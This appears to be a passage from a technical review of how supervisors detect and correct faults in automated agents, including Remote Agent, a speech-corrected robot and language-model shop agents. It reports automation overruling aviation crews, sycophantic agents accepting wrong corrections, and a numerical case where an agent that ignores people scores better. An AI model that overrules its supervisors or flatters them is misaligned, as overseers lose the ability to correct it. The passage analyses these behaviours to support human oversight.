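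Khanna and colleagues also state that people using the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug. That number is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in probability, so the threefold gain in recall is a better summary. The procedure helped with both kinds of bug, and people who used it found each of the ten bugs more often than people who did not.

Non-experts in the robot study chose better recoveries when the explanation included context. Here everyone received the same explanation, so the gain came from how people worked through it. The procedure combined written questions, a fixed order and labels, and the people who used it also spent significantly longer on the task, so the study cannot show which of these produced the gain. Labels that referred to counting, the game or AI concepts correlated with higher scores (correlations of about 0.5), but people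 who understood the agent better may simply have chosen better labels. In earlier studies of the procedure by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said it helped them organise their thoughts, and they used explanations based on the agent's predictions to show that those predictions were false.

Even with the procedure, participants earned less than a quarter of the credit, although the researchers had enlarged most of the bugs and limited the tree to a part that contained them all. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were too short. Someone investigating a real failure would have to search a far larger tree without knowing whether it contained an error.

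The researchers also told participants that the agent would lose and that their task was to look for problems, and both decisions the participants examined contained bugs. The study therefore cannot show how often people using the procedure would report faults in a sound agent. Most benchmarks for language-model agents have the same gap, because they contain only failed runs.

### Conditions unlike a control room

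In the first AutoCAMS experiment, faults came about every seven minutes. An operator in a real plant may wait months for one, and Manzey and colleagues note that the effects of working with an aid usually develop over months or years, not hours. A long quiet period could make people less attentive and would give them less practice at diagnosis. But professional operators know their plant much better than students with a day or two of training, so they have a better chance of spotting a reading that does not fit.

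The participants had little at stake. The AutoCAMS students received a fixed €40 or €70, the game players received a $20 gift card, and no crew or equipment was at risk. Higher stakes might lead people to check more carefully, but a real emergency can also bring time pressure and several alarms at once. Because these influences work in opposite directions, there is no simple way to correct the laboratory figures for them.

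Each AutoCAMS participant met only one or two false diagnoses, so 43 per cent is the share of people misled on the first occasion, not the share of false diagnoses that one supervisor would miss over years of work. The second experiment suggests that the rate drops after the first mistake, provided the supervisor finds out about it. Participants in AutoCAMS could easily find out, because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. In a plant where a wrong repair appears to work for a while, the supervisor might never learn that the diagnosis was false.

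### Telling the agent from the plant

Neither line of experiments asked people to decide whether the controller or the plant was faulty. In AutoCAMS, the original fault was always in the valves or sensors, never in the automatic control that ran them, though the aid could be wrong about which part had failed. In the game, the fault was always in the agent. A participant who always blamed the equipment in AutoCAMS, or the agent in the game, would therefore have been right every time about whether the controller or the plant was at fault.

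An experiment on that choice would need both kinds of fault, in random order and with similar symptoms, and some trials with no fault. A simple version could use the water tank. Participants would see the level settle at 0.90 metres, and the cause would be a blocked valve, a gauge that reads high or a network with an offset. In the trials with no fault, the level could fall for a while because users were drawing more water. Participants would choose which tests to run before naming a cause and ordering a repair.

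The kinds of errors people made in such an experiment would matter as much as their overall score. If they often blamed the network when a valve was blocked, but rarely blamed the valve when the network was bad, engineers who relied on their reports would retrain sound networks while the valves stayed blocked. The opposite bias would leave faulty networks in service. Participants would also need a way to tell the causes apart, such as a second gauge and an archived copy of the network. Without these, a low score would reflect the missing tools rather than the participants' judgement.

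## Correcting an agent's assessment or plan

Participants in the AutoCAMS experiments ordered repairs themselves. When an agent runs the plant, a supervisor who finds the fault may also have to correct the agent's assessment, its plan, or both, because the agent can keep acting on its own wrong diagnosis.

Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues (1991), in *Making intelligent systems team players*, evaluated NASA's intelligent fault-management systems to learn how designers could make people and software work together more effectively. In *User as intelligent agent*, Schreckenghost and Malin describe a person who both manages faults in the monitored process with the software and supervises the software itself. They argue that many apparent problems with the user interface are really problems with the underlying information. A clearer display doesn't help an operator if the diagnosis program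 never outputs the readings behind its conclusion. Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery (1992), in *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management*, therefore want designers to list the activities and information that people and programs need in order to coordinate, separately from the design of screens and controls.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two properties that designers should build in from the start. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability means that they can redirect it fluently when they see a need to intervene. (In control theory, observability means something else: whether engineers can work out a system's internal state from its outputs.)

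To correct an agent, an operator needs both information that reveals the error and the ability to intervene in time. Cruise's remote operators had live video within seconds of the collision but no chance to stop the car. The tank's operator can switch to manual at any time, but if the gauge reads too high, the operator will see no reason on the display to do so.

Automated systems can also counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to resolve a worsening situation. Rayo and colleagues found this in a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which Woods (2025) summarises in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. Crews may not know which system has authority over what, and if the automation's settings are hard to change, transfers of control can be late and abrupt. Because all 18 cases went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often corrections fail.

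### Five depths of correction

In the tank example, the gauge reads 0.1 metres too high, so it shows 1.00 metres when the true level has settled at 0.90. The command to the valve is 0.50. Suppose an agent estimates the level, diagnoses faults and sets the valve by the network's rule. It assesses the level as on target and every part as healthy. The supervisor has just measured 0.90 metres with the rod and can intervene in the agent at five depths.

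| Depth | The supervisor's correction | What the agent must recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | "The level is 0.90" | The current level and everything it concluded from the old figure |
| Conclusion | "The gauge is faulty" | The level from other evidence, and the diagnosis of any part it had judged by the gauge |
| Model or threshold | "Subtract 0.10 from the gauge" | Past readings, residuals and alarms under the new calibration |
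| Plan | "Hold 1.10 on the gauge" | Later steps and limits that the new target affects |
| Control | The supervisor sets the valve by hand | The level and its own running totals, given what the supervisor did |

If the agent uses the rod's figure once and then returns to the gauge, the correction does not last. The agent opens the valve to 0.70 for one minute, which raises the level to 0.92. The gauge then reads 1.02, so the agent closes the valve slightly, and ten minutes later the level is within about 2 millimetres of 0.90 again. If the agent instead treats 0.90 as the permanent level, the result is worse, because the valve command stays at 0.70 and the tank gains 2 centimetres a minute until it overflows. The agent has to treat the figure as the level at the time of measurement and infer from it that the gauge reads 0.10 too high.

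The supervisor can tell the agent that the gauge is faulty, but the agent may diagnose it as healthy again a minute later, because a constant offset in the readings leaves the plant residual at zero. The agent therefore has to store the supervisor's verdict and let it override the readings until somebody checks or repairs the gauge. It also needs another way to estimate the level. It could start from 0.90 and add up the flows, but if the users draw 0.051 a minute instead of 0.05, the estimate will be 6 centimetres off after an hour.

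If the agent applies a new calibration only to future readings, the recorded level drops from 1.00 to 0.90 in one minute with no matching outflow. That produces a residual of −0.10, five times as large as the leak's in the worked example, and the agent could report a burst pipe. Recalculating the earlier readings with the new calibration removes the false drop. The agent also has to stop applying the calibration when the fault ends. If a technician repairs the gauge and the agent goes on subtracting 0.10, the actual level will settle at 1.10.

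Ordering the agent to hold 1.10 on the gauge brings the true level to 1.0 metre but leaves the agent's assessment wrong. If a safety rule closes the valve whenever the gauge shows more than 1.05, the agent will follow the order only until the rule overrides it. Even without such a rule, the agent's next plan will start from the same wrong assessment.

Manual control works fastest. Two minutes with the valve fully open bring the level to 1.0 metre, and a half-open valve then holds it there. When the supervisor hands control back, the gauge shows 1.10 metres, so the network's rule gives a command of 0.30. If the controller has integral action and kept adding up the supposed error during ten minutes at 1.0 metre, it subtracts another 0.10 from the command, and the level begins to fall by 3 centimetres a minute. Engineers can prevent this extra reduction by freezing the accumulated error while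 a person has control. But the level will still return to 0.90 metres unless the supervisor corrects the agent's use of the gauge before handing control back.

### How ground operators could correct Remote Agent

The designers of Deep Space 1's Remote Agent provided for most of these corrections. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues explain in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* that their prototype assumed complete autonomy, and that they added the corrections after they began working with ground operators. The paper describes the full design, but the spacecraft carried only a subset of it.

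On a conventional mission, operators know where in the command sequence an update will arrive. Remote Agent made its own plans and left some of the timing to its executive, so operators couldn't know exactly what the spacecraft would be doing when a correction reached it. They could force it into a known state first, but that interrupts everything. They could have the correction wait for a suitable situation, but a fault might prevent that situation from occurring. It is safer to send information for the agent to use when it next needs it, or to change only details that don't affect its plans, but both options give operators less control.

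| Depth | What operators could send | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | A new diagnosis for a device | In the next plan, or at once if it declared a device failed while in use |
| Model or threshold | New parameter values, or changes to some of the models | At once or at a planned time |
| Plan | New goals, a ban on a device, or a complete plan | In the next plan; a complete plan had to start from standby |
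| Control | A file of commands | At once, or at set times from standby |

None of the messages designed for operators replaced a single reading. An operator who distrusted a sensor would instead declare it faulty.

Two of the messages let operators correct the diagnosis of a device separately from deciding whether the agent could use it. A health update changed the diagnosis made by Livingstone, the diagnosis program. A policy update declared a device usable or unusable without changing the diagnosis, and the planner avoided an unusable device regardless of what Livingstone had concluded. Operators could use a policy update to save a deteriorating but still working data recorder for an important observation. They could also stop the agent from using a device without first settling a disagreement about what was wrong with it.

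Once Remote Agent had classed a device as failed, only a health update could change that, even if operators had already got the device working again. If they declared a broken device healthy, the agent would try to use it, repeat its diagnosis and class it as failed again. Pell and colleagues accepted this because it wasted time without serious consequences. That is reasonable where trying the device is harmless and the failure shows in the readings. The same rule would help with the tank's gauge, because a gauge that the supervisor had declared failed would stay classed as failed even if its readings looked plausible, but somebody would have to remember to restore it after the repair.

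Reviving a device did not change the current plan. Planning periods could last for days during a long cruise, so the spacecraft might go on without a camera that operators had already restored. To use it sooner, they had to make the agent abandon its plan, go into standby and plan again. Even the next plan could leave the camera out if the update arrived just after the executive had requested that plan. The design left operators to allow for this and force a new plan when necessary.

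Changing a parameter could cause the agent's existing plan to fail. If operators slowed the spacecraft's turns, for example, a turn might take longer than the plan allowed. Pell and colleagues therefore routed such changes through the planner as goals. The planner could then allow for the slower turns, and would reschedule the change if the plan failed before the change was made. Operators could also put the change in a scheduled file of commands, but the planner had no information about the file's contents. If the plan failed before the file ran, the agent dropped the file, and the parameter kept its old value.

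Operators could also specify some steps of a plan and leave the rest to the agent. The planner checked these steps against its models and added whatever they required, but it did not check commands in a file. Pell and colleagues give the example of a fast turn to shake loose a partly opened solar panel. If operators commanded the turn from a file, they would have to make sure it didn't coincide with a photograph that required the spacecraft to hold still. Direct commands were still useful as a last resort, because the executive continued to accept them when the deadlock stopped its plan in flight.

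Remote Agent also stopped planning and waited for help if it could not find a plan or if its plans kept failing. It did not do this when a plan was working but was based on a wrong diagnosis, so operators had to find those cases themselves. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues expected crews on Mars to have similar needs and to want more or less detail and control depending on the situation.

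### Spoken corrections to a robot

A learned policy has no list of device states for a supervisor to edit, but some policies accept corrections in ordinary language. Shi, Hu and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot in *Yell At Your Robot* (2024). One neural network selects a short instruction based on the scene, such as "pick up the bag", and a second network turns that instruction into arm movements. When a person says "move a bit to the left", those words temporarily replace the first network's instruction.

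The robot packed items into a bag, made trail mix and cleaned a plate. Live corrections raised performance from 15 to 50 per cent. The system also stored each correction with the images that preceded it, and the researchers later retrained the first network on these pairs. Retraining raised performance from the same 15 per cent to 45 per cent. The second network did not change during retraining, so corrections could only use movements it had already learned.

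A spoken correction changes one step of the plan but not the robot's perception. The first network chooses its instructions from recent observations, which do not include the user's words. Without retraining to make the correction last, the network can therefore return to the rejected instruction once the user stops speaking, unless the scene has changed enough to require a different one.

Retraining on users' corrections can also make the wrong correction last. Suppose somebody has knocked the scene camera, so the arm reaches 2.6 centimetres too far to the right, and users keep telling it to move left. After retraining, the robot may generate that instruction itself. When a technician straightens the camera, the arm may then miss on the other side. Checking the stored corrections could help engineers catch this before they retrain. Mixed corrections suggest a variety of errors, but if nearly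 all of them are to move left, a constant offset in a camera or joint is a likely cause.

The human operators who demonstrated the tasks for the training data sometimes made mistakes and then corrected them. A network trained on all of the demonstrations might learn to make the mistakes before correcting them. Shi and colleagues therefore had the operators press one foot pedal to mark a new instruction and another to mark a correction, and removed the segments that led up to a correction.

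### Language-model agents that revise

Telling a language-model agent that it is wrong may not give it any new information to reason from. The shop agent, for example, ordered coffee filters because it put the stock at 12 packs when 50 were available. The effect of telling it to "check again" depends on what caused that error.

If the model misread a correct answer from the stock tool, reading it again may be enough. If the model made up the figure, a request to check again may prompt it to call the tool. But a stale cache will probably return 12 again, and a scaffold that cut the tool's answer short will cut it again. The agent then confirms its mistake, and the supervisor may take the repeated figure as independent support. Counting the stock on the shelf gives the right figure in all four cases, but it does not repair the cache or the scaffold, so the same error could recur with the next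 product.

Two earlier examples support this. The language model that wrote fault detectors for a water network did worse without the plant's records, although the records could also have improved its first draft. The agents that revised a robot's policy did far better with a log of each meaningful step than with feedback on whole episodes.

Revising a plan more often does not always improve the outcome. In Kraishan's tests, the reasoning models changed their plans more often after a fault but did not complete the tasks more often.

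Correcting a wrong figure also requires correcting everything the agent derived from it. The statement "12 packs left, below the minimum" may remain in the text the model receives at each later step, next to the supervisor's correction. The order for 50 packs stands until the agent or a person cancels it. If the scaffold shortens a long conversation, it may drop the correction and keep the original statement. Storing corrections separately, with their source and time, and inserting them at every step would prevent this.

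### When the supervisor is wrong

Sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user regardless of the evidence, matters for fault diagnosis because supervisors make mistakes, and an agent that accepts every correction will accept the wrong ones too. The AutoCAMS participants who followed a false diagnosis would have passed the error on to any agent that accepted their diagnosis without checking it.

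The harm depends on how often the agent is right to begin with. Suppose a supervisor objects to 80 per cent of an agent's wrong diagnoses and 5 per cent of its right ones, and that an objection to a wrong diagnosis always supplies the right one. Suppose also that when the agent states its contrary evidence, the supervisor withdraws 60 per cent of the mistaken objections and 10 per cent of the justified ones. The table shows how many of 1,000 diagnoses would end up wrong. (The percentages are only for illustration.)

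| What the agent does with an objection | Agent right 90% of the time | Agent right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 100 | 20 |
| Accepts it | 65 | 53 |
| States its contrary evidence, then complies | 46 | 25 |

Accepting every objection helps the weaker agent but makes the stronger one much worse. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 94 per cent. Stating the evidence first works better than accepting them all in both columns, because it removes more mistaken objections than justified ones.

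On these numbers, the stronger agent would do slightly better still by ignoring people altogether, but the 98 per cent accuracy figure describes ordinary operation. If a gauge reads high, the agent can be wrong every minute while all its data look normal, and a supervisor with a measuring rod may be the only independent check. The agent cannot tell from its own accuracy record which situation it is in. If it can overrule the supervisor, it can also block the only correction that would have worked, as automation could in the aviation cases. This is the main argument for complying after objecting. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) counts negotiation during the task as part of directability, so an agent that objects can still be directable.

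The objection is more useful if it names the source of each piece of evidence. The tank's agent could point out that the level reads 1.00, the plant residual is zero and the command is normal, but all three depend on the same gauge. A supervisor who can see this has good reason to trust the rod. If a second gauge also reads 1.00, the supervisor should measure again.

By stating its evidence, an agent may persuade a supervisor to withdraw a justified correction. Some AutoCAMS participants opened every reading that contradicted the aid and still followed it. Woods also reports a study in which explanations from an AI did not improve the joint performance of people and software. If the agent's evidence led supervisors to withdraw 35 per cent of all their objections, justified or not, the weaker agent in the table would end up with 77 wrong diagnoses, compared with 65 if it accepted every objection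 without comment.

If a delay could cause harm, the agent should comply first and object afterwards. If an order is hard to reverse and there is time, the agent can pause for the supervisor to confirm it, since a short pause does little harm.

Remote Agent's designers relied on ground checks for much of the protection against bad corrections. Before sending a new goal, operators were to test it on a ground copy of the software that stored the mission's goals. Pell and colleagues also wanted a list of messages that were safe to send at any time, with closer scrutiny for all others. These checks can catch a correction that conflicts with the plan, but not a mistaken diagnosis that is consistent with it.

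### Checking that a correction took effect

An agent's reply that it has understood a correction shows only that the message arrived. A better check is to predict what the correction should change and then measure it. After the supervisor corrects the tank's gauge by 0.10, the command should rise from 0.50 to 0.70 in the next minute, and the rod should show 0.92 metres after one minute and about 0.99 after ten. If the command stays at 0.50, the agent has not applied the correction. If the command rises but the level does not, the valve may be blocked as well.

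The level has to come from the rod, because the agent's display shows only what its corrected model calculates. If the supervisor had entered the wrong offset, the display would still settle at 1.00.

Remote Agent's operators could trace the effects of a correction in several records. Suppose they had declared the camera healthy. A schematic display showed Livingstone's current diagnosis of each device, and another display showed which plan steps had finished, were running or had failed. If Livingstone listed the camera as healthy but no step used it, either the agent had not yet made a new plan or the plan did not need the camera. The camera's telemetry would show whether it had actually switched on. Pell and colleagues point out that raw telemetry is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent is doing, so operators needed the displays as well.

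A developer can test the shop agent by repeating the original situation in a test copy, with both the stale figure of 12 and the supervisor's correction present, and checking whether the agent orders again. A second test should use a shelf that holds only 12 packs. If the agent doesn't order in the second test, the correction has introduced a new fault in which the agent disregards the stock tool even when its figure is right.

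A correction can also work at first and disappear later. On Deep Space 1, operators had to specify whether a new parameter value should go into working memory, permanent memory or both. If they changed only working memory, a reset could bring back the old value. Reloading an agent's prompt or retraining a policy on old data can also undo a correction, so the supervisor should repeat the check after any reset, reload or retraining.
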